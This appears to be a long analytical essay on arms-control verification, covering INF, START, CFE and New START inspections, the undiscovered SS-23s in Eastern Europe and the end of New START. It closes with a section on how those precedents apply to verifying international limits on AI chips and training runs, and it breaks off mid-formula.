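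None of these arguments shows that the Soviets had no hidden missiles. They depend on American satellites and other intelligence detecting the activity around a hidden force. Lajoie also saw his inspectors' role as secondary. A year into the treaty, he said that "by far the more crucial capability remains the National Technical Means," because satellites covered the whole Soviet Union and not just the listed sites. He hoped that within three years the job at Votkinsk would be "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity".

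### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In March 1990 the United States learned that for about five years it had missed a group of SS-23s, a type of shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had declared 200 SS-23s in December 1987 and 239 in June 1988, and had destroyed the last of the 239 in October 1989.

*Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (Roanoke Times, 7 March 1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Secretary of State Baker wrote to Shevardnadze asking for an explanation. A later Roanoke Times report (1990) said the United States had questioned Moscow after an East German news report about the missiles. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, traces the discovery to East Germany's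 announcement that it was destroying some SS-23s. These accounts may all be true, but none credits the discovery to a satellite or an INF inspector.

By 28 March Moscow had confirmed that it had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, but the number took longer to establish. A State Department spokeswoman said the Czechoslovak government had reported receiving 72 missiles. On the day her statement appeared in print, a Czechoslovak official named Dobrovsky spoke of fewer than ten, according to a headline in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), an American collection of translated press reports. Hyde wrote that local officials' statements had first suggested as many as 100 in Eastern Europe and later fewer than 50. Some of these people may have been counting launchers and others missiles.

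The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives a later figure of 72 missiles in all, 24 for each country. The 72 attributed to Czechoslovakia was therefore probably the total for all three countries. The Soviets declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, so almost a quarter of the 311 known missiles were outside the declaration.

American estimates of the number of SS-23s had been far too low. A table in the Los Angeles Times on the day of the signing listed 20, and a 1988 Pentagon publication listed more than 75. Critics had accused the Soviet Union of understating its SS-20s because it declared fewer than some American estimates, but its SS-23 declaration left out 72 missiles even though it was much higher than the American figures.

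### Whether the treaty covered them

The Soviet Union argued that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and that the three countries were not parties to it. American officials accepted at the time that the date mattered. The treaty did not cover missiles transferred before December 1987, but a later transfer would have been a violation.

East Germany said it had received its missiles in 1985. Hyde doubted that American intelligence could confirm the date, since it had not known about the missiles. The claim is plausible, because the communists had recently lost power in East Germany and the new authorities had little reason to protect Moscow. It is a little odd, though, that the Soviet Union would have given its allies the SS-23 so early, since the Los Angeles Times table dates the missile's first deployment to the same year.

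Even if the transfers were legal, the United States could reasonably complain that the Soviets had not disclosed them. It accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith, because all SS-23s were supposed to be declared and destroyed. Hyde could not establish that Soviet negotiators had ever denied the transfers, but he pointed to numerous discussions in which they should have mentioned them. The Soviets had another obvious opportunity in June 1988, when they corrected their total from 200 to 239.

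Hyde was especially angry about the comparison with West Germany's Pershing IAs. The Soviet Union had demanded that the treaty cover those missiles while keeping quiet about its own allies' SS-23s. By Rogers's count, West Germany had 72 Pershing IAs, the same number as the SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

The United States was partly responsible for the legal gap. According to Richter, the Soviets had wanted a treaty with more parties so that it would bind West Germany, but the United States insisted on an agreement between the two superpowers alone. The resulting treaty covered neither West Germany's Pershings, which were widely known, nor East Germany's missiles, which were not.

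Moscow also said that the transferred missiles were only for conventional warheads. Hyde reported doubts about this. Those doubts are supported by the Arms Control Association's report that the United States later persuaded the countries concerned to destroy the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads.

The Senate voted in August 1990 to demand a report on the affair before the next treaty on strategic weapons was signed. President Bush included the affair in the annual compliance report he sent to Congress in February 1991 (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, 1991). According to Ford, the two governments eventually resolved the matter, but getting rid of the missiles took longer. Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed theirs by 1997. Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had fewer than ten that were thought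 to work, and that July they apparently rejected an American request to destroy them, citing cost, the environment and national security. Richter dates the end of the allied countries' missiles to 2002.

### Why inspectors had not found them

American inspectors had been in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since the summer of 1988, but they could visit only Soviet missile sites on the treaty's list and had no right to enter East German or Czechoslovak army bases. Bulgaria had no listed sites.

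The baseline counts could not have revealed the transfers either. An inspector who found the declared number of SS-23s at a Soviet base could confirm only that the declaration was accurate for that base. The treaty required each side to declare the missiles it had, but not how many it had built or given away. If the Soviets had also handed over production records for the SS-23, with figures for test launches and exports, analysts could have looked for a gap between the missiles built and the missiles declared, but they would still have had to trust the records. Monitors arrived at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-23, about three years after the date East Germany gave for its transfer.

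The right to inspect suspect sites, which Washington had dropped in 1987, would probably not have helped. It would have had to cover the armies of countries outside the treaty, and someone would have had to suspect a particular base. Hyde stressed that the United States had not known enough to suspect anything. The discovery came after the political upheaval in Eastern Europe, without which he thought Washington would have remained "totally in the dark".

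Hyde was a critic of arms control, but the facts support him on this point. They also weaken Nitze's case, because the unit that held the missiles in East Germany presumably trained with them and maintained them, and American intelligence had not recognised that activity. A hidden SS-20 force would have been a more important target, with larger missiles and longer test flights, and analysts were looking for it. The SS-23s were fewer, and nobody was checking for them in the armies that held them. The failure therefore does not show that the United States would have missed several hundred SS-20s, but it does show that senators in 1988 were given too strong an assurance that a hidden force would be noticed.

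Ford's review of the compliance reports, which runs to 2020, contains no evidence of a secret Soviet SS-20 force. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its SS-20 bases lay in several independent countries, and officers and officials had many chances to reveal a secret force. A hidden force of 300 missiles is therefore unlikely, but most of this evidence comes from later history rather than from the inspections.

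### Would inspectors have found the 9M729?

The American accusation of 2014 concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to Ford, its covert development probably began in the mid-2000s and its flight tests began in 2008, seven years after the inspections ended. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. If inspections had continued under the same rules, they probably would not have discovered the missile.

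The resident inspectors watched only one Russian plant, Votkinsk, where they looked for ballistic missiles the size of an SS-20. The 9M729 cruise missile came from a different organisation, Novator. Even at Votkinsk, a cruise missile could have left in a lorry too short for the inspectors to be allowed to open.

The flight tests would have been no easier for inspectors to check. Podvig and Woolf explain that, by the American account, Russia tested the missile to a banned range from a fixed launcher and then to a shorter range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so the violation was using the same missile for both sets of tests. INF inspectors had no right to attend flight tests, and they could not have determined a new cruise missile's range with their tape measures. Podvig and Woolf point out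 that the inspection procedures suited the missiles of the 1980s and could not establish the characteristics of new ones.

Inspectors would have had their best chance of finding the missile once it was in service. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Russia deployed it in December 2016, with one unit at the Kapustin Yar test site and another at a different base. American inspectors had watched SS-20s being destroyed at Kapustin Yar, so under the old rules they might have been able to return at short notice. But they could have searched only the area on the agreed site diagram, and Russia could have kept the new launchers outside it.

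By then the discovery would not have been new. American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to the same press reports, and the United States had raised the matter with Russia in 2013. An inspection might have been more useful for settling whether the missiles from the two launchers were identical. The United States never gave Russia or the public its evidence on this. Comparing the two missiles side by side could have helped, but Russia would have had to agree to a new procedure and produce the right missiles.

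After the treaty ended in August 2019, Russia announced its own moratorium on deploying missiles of these ranges. The moratorium gave nobody a right to inspect, and Moscow never published its exact terms, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* (2025). Other governments could check compliance only with satellites and similar means. Russia had offered mutual inspections as part of a wider deal on its Iskander-K missiles and American missile-defence sites in Eastern Europe, but did not persuade the other side. It dropped the moratorium in August 2025, as it prepared to deploy a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik.

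## What START, CFE and New START kept and dropped

Three later treaties adopted large parts of the INF inspection system. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990 limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and New START of April 2010 limited those of the United States and Russia. All three set ceilings instead of a ban, so inspectors had to check weapons that their owners could legally keep.

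| Task | INF | CFE | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Missiles, launchers and sites | Units, equipment and sites | Missiles, bombers, launchers, sites and the warheads attributed to each type | Missiles, bombers, launchers, sites and the warheads actually deployed |
| Confirm | Baseline inspections | Extra inspections in the first 120 days | Baseline inspections | Routine inspections and exhibitions of weapons |
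| Watch destruction | Every elimination | No limit on inspections | Elimination inspections | Inspections at elimination facilities |
| Return at short notice | 20 visits a year, later 15, then 10 | Annual quota for each host country | Several types, including warhead counts | 18 visits a year by each side |
| Monitor production | Votkinsk and Magna | None | Votkinsk, and briefly Pavlograd | None, but 48-hour notices from the owner |
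| Visit undeclared places | No right | Yes, but the host could refuse | "Suspect sites" listed in the treaty | No right |

### Counting warheads on missiles in service

START let each side deploy up to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 "accountable" warheads, according to NTI. INF inspectors could ignore warheads because every missile had to be eliminated. Under START, missiles stayed in service, and a crew could add warheads to one without changing anything a satellite could see.

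START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. If a country had 100 missiles of a type counted as carrying four warheads and secretly put eight on each, it would have 400 warheads too many but still the right number of missiles. Inspectors therefore had to look under the nose cone to check how many warheads a missile carried.

The START inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out how inspectors checked the number of warheads on a missile. Once they had chosen a missile, the host could not remove any warheads from its front section until they had finished. The host's crew could take off the nose cone out of the inspectors' sight, but the inspectors could afterwards check the work area, including the space under the nose cone, for removed warheads. The crew could also cover the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors then had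 up to 15 minutes to look from no more than five metres away and confirm that the missile carried no more than its attributed number. If the host said that a covered object was not a warhead, the host had to prove it.

New START changed how warheads were counted. Under START, a missile that could carry eight warheads but carried only four might still count as eight. New START counted the warheads actually on board, so inspectors needed an exact figure rather than an upper limit. They could count the warheads on one missile per inspection, and NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that the host had to cover each warhead separately. A single sheet over the whole group would have prevented an exact count.

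Inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile per visit, so they were checking a sample. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten random counts would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 50 did, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. But a country would have needed to cheat on many missiles to gain much, and that would have made it more likely that inspectors would find one.

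### Serial numbers for mobile missiles

A ceiling on mobile missiles also revived the problem of counting the same missile twice. START addressed this with "unique identifiers". The owner marked each mobile intercontinental missile, or its launch canister, with a production number it never reused, and gave the other side a list of the numbers. When a new missile was about to leave a monitored plant, the owner told the monitors its number, and they could read it at the gate. Inspectors could read it again at the missile's base, after field exercises and when the missile was due to be destroyed.

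Listing missiles by number gave a ceiling some of the advantages of a ban. If an inspector found a missile whose number was not on the list, that missile was undeclared, even if its owner was well below the limit.

The weakness was that the owner applied the numbers, using its own technology, and could have put the same number on two missiles. Both could have passed inspection unless inspectors saw them at nearly the same time. To cheat this way, the owner would also have had to keep the second missile away from every place where inspectors might compare the two.

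According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, START's rules together let each side follow the other's missiles throughout their service lives. Inspectors counted and measured the missiles when they entered the force, checked them while they were deployed and confirmed their elimination. Under the INF Treaty, this had been necessary for only three years.

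### Suspect sites on a list

START also gave inspectors the right to visit "suspect sites". The name recalls the inspections that Washington proposed and then abandoned in 1987, but the right was much narrower because the two sides listed the sites in the treaty's memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union* names three on the Soviet side: Petropavlovsk in Kazakhstan, and Bershet' and Zlatoust in Russia. Inspectors went there to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages.

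Cheating therefore seemed technically possible at these sites, and inspections there did not require a suspicious satellite picture first. The United States had reason to worry about secret assembly because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START and feared that some could be hidden. The same argument had arisen over the SS-20s, and a list of three sites could settle only a small part of it.

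### Inspecting armies in Europe

Under the INF Treaty, each inspected country had only one inspecting country. Twenty-two countries signed the CFE Treaty, and it gained more members after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. Several members might want to inspect the same army.

The treaty therefore limited how many inspections each country had to accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* calls this limit the "passive quota" and the limit on how many a country could carry out the "active quota". The passive quota depended on how many "objects of verification" a country had. An object was usually a brigade, regiment or separately located battalion with equipment that the treaty limited. Depots, repair units, training centres and airfields could also be objects. An airfield qualified, for example, if at least six combat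 aircraft or helicopters regularly flew from it.

A hypothetical country with 200 objects and a quota of 15 per cent would have to accept a total of 30 inspections a year from all the other members. If five neighbours each wanted ten, they would have to share the 30. A government could reduce the number of inspections it had to accept by treating battalions within 15 kilometres of their regiment's headquarters as part of the regiment, so that a regiment and three nearby battalions could count as one object instead of four.

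Under the CFE Treaty, the host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site if it fell within the host's quota. The quota was higher for the first 120 days, when inspectors checked the opening declarations, and lower for the next three years, when countries made their cuts. Inspections to watch most of those cuts did not count against the quota. The quota rose again for another 120 days so that inspectors could check what remained, and a permanent annual quota applied after that. The INF Treaty did not need a second round of counting because it required the elimination of all the missiles it covered.

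Inspectors could also request "challenge inspections" of specified areas that had not been declared, under a separate quota. Some forces could be inspected only this way. Tanks belonging to naval infantry, for example, counted towards a country's ceiling, but naval infantry units were not objects of verification. The host could refuse a challenge inspection, which might arouse suspicion but would keep the inspectors out.

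### Why nobody watched the tank factories

The CFE Treaty had no portal monitoring, probably because it limited equipment in service within the zone, not production. A tank still at the factory or awaiting export did not count. A new tank leaving the gate might lawfully be going to a foreign buyer or to a unit east of the Urals, and monitors there could not have told where it was going. At Votkinsk, by contrast, any SS-20 leaving the plant would have violated the INF Treaty, whatever its destination.

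Portal monitoring under CFE would also have meant watching far too many factory gates. Under INF, the Americans could monitor the Soviet Union's permitted mobile missile at one plant with one working exit. The five categories of conventional weapons covered by CFE came from many factories in many countries, and each factory would have needed its own resident team. The military benefit would have been small, since each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks and a few dozen extra would hardly have mattered. Counting tanks where they were in service was more useful.

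Reciprocity would have been a problem too, because European and Soviet factories would have had foreign monitors but American factories would not. The United States and Canada had no territory in the treaty's zone, so the Federation of American Scientists' analysis treats the United States as a country that stations forces there and never as the inspected country.

Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023.

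### Votkinsk under two treaties

START provided for portal monitoring at three plants, but only one had monitors for long, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The agency, part of the Pentagon, absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1998.

American monitors began work under START in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which had assembled a different intercontinental missile, the SS-24. The United States and Ukraine ended the Pavlograd operation that May and made the plant a suspect site instead. Russia had the right to monitor Thiokol's plant at Promontory, Utah, which had assembled the Peacekeeper missile, but appears never to have set up a post there. That right ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the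 Peacekeeper.

Five weeks later the INF inspections ended and the Russians left Magna, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START. They had been working there under both treaties since 1995, and a U.S. Department of Defense list of START agreements includes a separate one on combining the two jobs.

When the rights under the INF Treaty expired, monitors could no longer take X-ray images of missiles, because START did not allow it. They still measured vehicles, looked inside any that could hold a missile, and measured each canister. They also recorded the identifier on every SS-25 and on its successor, the SS-27.

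The loss of CargoScan in 2001 mattered much less than the wait for it in 1990, because the last SS-20 had been gone for ten years. Under START the main task was to count the mobile missiles Russia was making, and numbered canisters were enough for that. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) describes the purpose of monitoring as providing some assurance that Russia was not preparing to break out of the treaty with missiles designed to be hard to find.

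By then the work had become about as uneventful as Lajoie had once hoped. In November 2009, the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk reported that experts had been debating whether the Americans were still at Votkinsk.

### The departure of December 2009

Americans had been at the plant's gate for more than 21 years when the right to monitor it expired with START on 5 December 2009. The last 20 American inspectors left the day before, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009).

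In Washington, each party blamed the other's administration. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the two governments had signed documents on 20 October on how to close the post. Litovkin (2009), in *"Bulava" Was Left Unsupervised*, had told Russian readers on 20 November of the planned closure, but the October agreement had not been public in the United States. Congressional officials said the Obama administration had told them it "got stuck" with a deal made under President George W. Bush.

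Paula DeSutter, who had been Bush's assistant secretary of state for verification, disputed this. She had sent Moscow a proposal in November 2008 that did not include Votkinsk, but said that it was not an agreement and that Obama's negotiators could have added the plant. The Bush administration had wanted to limit only deployed warheads, so it did not need to count every missile Russia built. Obama had gone back to limiting missiles as well, so she thought it made sense for him to keep the monitors.

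Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, replied that Obama's team could not have reopened the previous year's accord. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) took the newspaper's report as confirmation that Bush's officials had made the concession. DeSutter may well have been right that nothing was binding, but Moscow had seen an American proposal without monitoring at Votkinsk, which would have made it harder to argue that the monitors were indispensable.

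Reports also differ on how hard the Obama administration tried to keep Americans at the plant. AFP wrote that the United States had pushed for an extension and Moscow had refused, while The Washington Times wrote that the administration had decided not to seek another agreement to keep them there. Both could be true if American negotiators wanted monitoring in the new treaty but did not seek a separate arrangement for the months before it.

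### The Russian objection

Russia argued for equal treatment. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source close to the talks as saying that Russia had not monitored similar American plants since 2001 and that plenty of other measures were available. The agency says the Russians left Utah because American missile production had ended, but it seems to confuse Magna with Promontory.

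The complaint was fair. START gave both sides the same right, but only Russia was still building missiles of the relevant kind, so Americans could record every new missile leaving Votkinsk while Russia had no comparable source of information about the United States. Until 2001, the Russian post at Magna had at least made the American presence at Votkinsk easier to defend in Moscow.

Russia had other grievances besides the monitoring at Votkinsk. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Moscow had long argued that START's verification rules and America's larger number of missiles and bombers gave the United States an unfair advantage. Moscow was developing two new missile systems and also wanted to stop sharing telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight. According to Brookings' *The End of START*, telemetry appeared to matter more to Washington than Votkinsk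 did. New START kept an exchange of some telemetry and dropped the monitoring at Votkinsk.

### The American critics

Republican critics thought nothing could replace inspectors at the factory gate. A senior Senate aide told The Washington Times that without monitoring at Votkinsk "Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles". Another said mobile missiles could not be counted from space and that American estimates had been "radically bad" before START.

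American intelligence had been wrong about both the SS-20 and the SS-23, which supports the second aide, because a monitor who records each missile does not have to estimate. The warning about hundreds of missiles is less convincing. By the same newspaper's account, Russia had built only dozens since START monitoring began 15 years earlier. To build hundreds, it would have had to raise production enormously and find crews, launchers and bases, all without American satellites detecting it.

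Kimball said that regular inspections, data exchanges and tracking of test flights could also help the United States work out how many missiles Russia was making, and that the importance of losing monitoring at Votkinsk would depend on what replaced it.

### Notices instead of monitors

NTI notes that New START required each side to tell the other within 48 hours when any missile covered by the treaty left a factory. The treaty also extended the identifiers from mobile missiles to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. An inspector at a base could read a missile's number and check it against the notices.

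Relying on Russia's own notices was a weaker check on production than stationing American monitors at Votkinsk, who would have seen a missile that Russia had not announced. Without them, the United States would learn of such a missile only if inspectors later saw it at a base or intelligence agencies found it.

The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons why the United States could accept this. The United States had counted Russian missiles for 15 years and no longer worried much about a hidden stock from Soviet times, since any such missiles would be old and probably poorly maintained. Russia also had less reason to cheat, because most analysts expected its forces to shrink with or without a treaty as it retired old missiles. Both countries wanted a cheaper and simpler system that interfered less with their forces.

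These were good reasons in 2010, but they relied on recent knowledge, which would become less useful as Russia replaced its old missiles, and on relations with Moscow, which could get worse. Without the monitors, the United States depended more on visits to bases, which required Russia's continuing cooperation.

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, after 14 months in which neither side could inspect the other's long-range forces. In the first 11 months, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notices, and the United States made 16 inspections and Russia 17. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the usual rate before the pandemic at 18 inspections a year. The negotiators had gone into enough detail to specify that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape.

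### From the pandemic to the end of New START

The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. On 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing American inspections. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. By then no inspector had visited a base for almost three years, although some accounts, including CFR's, date the end of inspections to 2023.

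New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to its main numerical limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a good idea but the United States never formally replied. On 11 February 2026, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian officials reportedly also discussed a six-month understanding at talks in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

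The hardest part of such promises to check is the number of warheads on each missile, which is where START's inspectors had been most useful. Satellite images can still be used to count missile silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads are under a nose cone. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation for New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles if the United States began to expand its deployed force. Without inspections, either side might also wrongly suspect the other of adding warheads.

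The Trump administration says it wants a better treaty that also covers China and all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than anything in the table above, because warheads for short-range weapons can be stored away from any missile, and none of these treaties let inspectors count stored warheads.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make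 deep cuts first, but it is too early to say whether that was a change of policy.

The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) also reports that he thought the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, had reported in February that no binding limits or inspections remained between the United States and Russia. By early December the two countries had not agreed on any replacement.

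## What the experience suggests for verifying AI agreements

Some researchers who want governments to limit artificial intelligence have looked to the INF Treaty for methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States, China and any country willing to join them. It cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for letting each party verify the others' compliance itself and for protecting satellites from interference.

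The INF Treaty is strongest as a precedent for verifying hardware, because governments could declare, count, track and destroy computer chips much as they did missiles. The precedent is much weaker for verifying what the chips compute, which is usually what an AI agreement would try to limit.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights in a training run, in which specialised processors called AI chips process huge amounts of text and other data, often for months. The chips are in data centres, buildings full of computers with heavy supplies of power and cooling. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a leading developer needs thousands of chips.

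The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the inspectors' approval.

Two other studies concentrate on methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China could check each other if either was prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. (Mauricio Baker,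 the lead author, is not the Baker who helped write the 1983 study of how inspectors might check a future INF treaty.)

### Declaring the data centres

Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each government would list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list every 90 days, compared with every six months under the INF Treaty. Inspectors might have the right to reach any such facility within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. The INF limit was nine hours after inspectors named a site.

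A rule confining large clusters of chips to declared sites would give inspectors an advantage they had under the INF Treaty, which confined missiles to declared areas. A large cluster anywhere else would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what it was computing.

The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would need about 100 weeks to reach 10²⁴. A cheat limited to 16 chips would take 100 times as long as one using 1,600. That is roughly the standard Scher and Thiergart propose for verification against a determined state.

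A cheat could try to link many small groups of chips in different places. The draft treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work on the same job. But methods for training across distant sites are improving, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may eventually have to watch quite small data centres.

Chips that already exist would be the hardest to find. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. They doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find a secret data centre unless it was very large, perhaps with more than 50,000 chips. American agencies could not agree on the number of SS-20s, which were much easier to recognise than racks of computers.

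Unlike the INF Treaty, the draft allows "challenge inspections" of places where a government suspects a violation. An executive council would have to approve them. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so each might be able to block an inspection of itself.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors at a large data centre would have to rely on a sample, whereas INF inspectors could count every missile at a base. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this sampling now with existing technology, if governments let them in.

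Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and has secretly removed or altered 1 per cent of them. If inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them are present and unaltered is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing or altered.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of bad chips and hardly at all on the total. With a million declared chips, 300 checks would be enough to detect a 1 per cent violation, but that violation would involve 10,000 chips. Smaller violations take many more checks to find, as this table for 100,000 declared chips shows. The last column uses the draft treaty's estimate for 16 H100s and assumes that larger groups work just as efficiently.

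| Chips missing or altered | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time those chips would need for 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 29 | 1 day |
| 1,000 | About 300 | 11 days |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 16 weeks |
| 10 | About 25,900 | 3 years |

A loss of 1 per cent is therefore serious. If the missing chips were H100s, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than two weeks. To rule out a violation that took four months, inspectors would have to check almost 3,000 chips.

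The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, and each check must reliably detect a violation. A missing chip is easy to notice if its serial number is on the list, but an altered one may look normal. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need about 600 checks to find a violation involving 1 per cent of the chips.

Even a perfect sample would not reveal chips that the country never declared. INF inspectors had the same problem with the undeclared SS-23s in Eastern Europe. The sample also would not show what the chips were computing. All 100,000 could be in their racks and being used for a forbidden training run.

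### Following chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024) calculates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, while each controlled type of nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield would use this concentration to persuade countries to accept inspection, by denying advanced chips to those that refused.

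An AI chip would usually be legal, so monitors at a chip plant would need to know where it went next, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk were looking for a missile that was always illegal. A closer model is START's numbering of mobile missiles, which let inspectors follow each one from the factory to its destruction. The draft treaty would similarly require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

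An owner could duplicate a START number, but a chip's identity might be harder to fake. Some chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that could prove their identity. Servers around the world could also roughly locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, because each reply time would set a maximum distance between the chip and that server. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected it would be at least two years before chips were secure enough to withstand a capable state.

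By one estimate, a separate device, in a tamper-proof case around an existing chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would first have to find the chips.

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate any treaty with China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the treaty on which those inspections are based. The INF Treaty also needed separate agreements with countries that had missiles on their soil but were not parties to it.

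### Arriving too late

Short-notice visits would be less useful at a data centre than at a missile base. An SS-20 was difficult to move in the nine hours before inspectors arrived, especially under satellite surveillance. But a data-centre operator could stop a forbidden training run in minutes, save the results and start permitted work. The inspectors would find every chip in place but learn little about what the chips had been used for the day before.

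Inspectors would need a record of what the chips have done. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps this record and lets inspectors test it. The operator then has to show that the chip time not accounted for was too short for a forbidden run.

That could be a demanding standard. Based on the draft treaty's estimate, 10²⁴ operations take about 270,000 H100 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of those, the remaining 360,000 would still be more than enough for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the data centre's chip-hours for the whole month would not be enough to reach it.

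AI inspectors would therefore rely more on continuous monitoring, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Cameras and entry controls could show whether anyone was removing chips, and governments could install them without waiting for new technology. The monitors at Votkinsk could only protest when missiles left without an X-ray, but the draft treaty would give inspectors more power over permitted training runs above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it began.

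### Certifying a shutdown

Destroying chips would be much like destroying missiles. Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. The INF Treaty used a similar rule for missile canisters, which counted as full unless their owner proved otherwise.

Destroying every chip in a data centre would not destroy the models trained there. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and a copy will run on other suitable chips. Inspectors could watch an operator delete one copy without learning whether others existed. The INF Treaty also let the parties keep their warheads, but these posed little threat without their missiles.

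The draft treaty would leave part of this problem unsolved. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think governments could stop people using those models. They would instead ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations.

### A limit that loses its meaning

The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long in 1988 and would have been the same length in 2001. An AI agreement has no such fixed measurement, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

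Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of training operations *F*:

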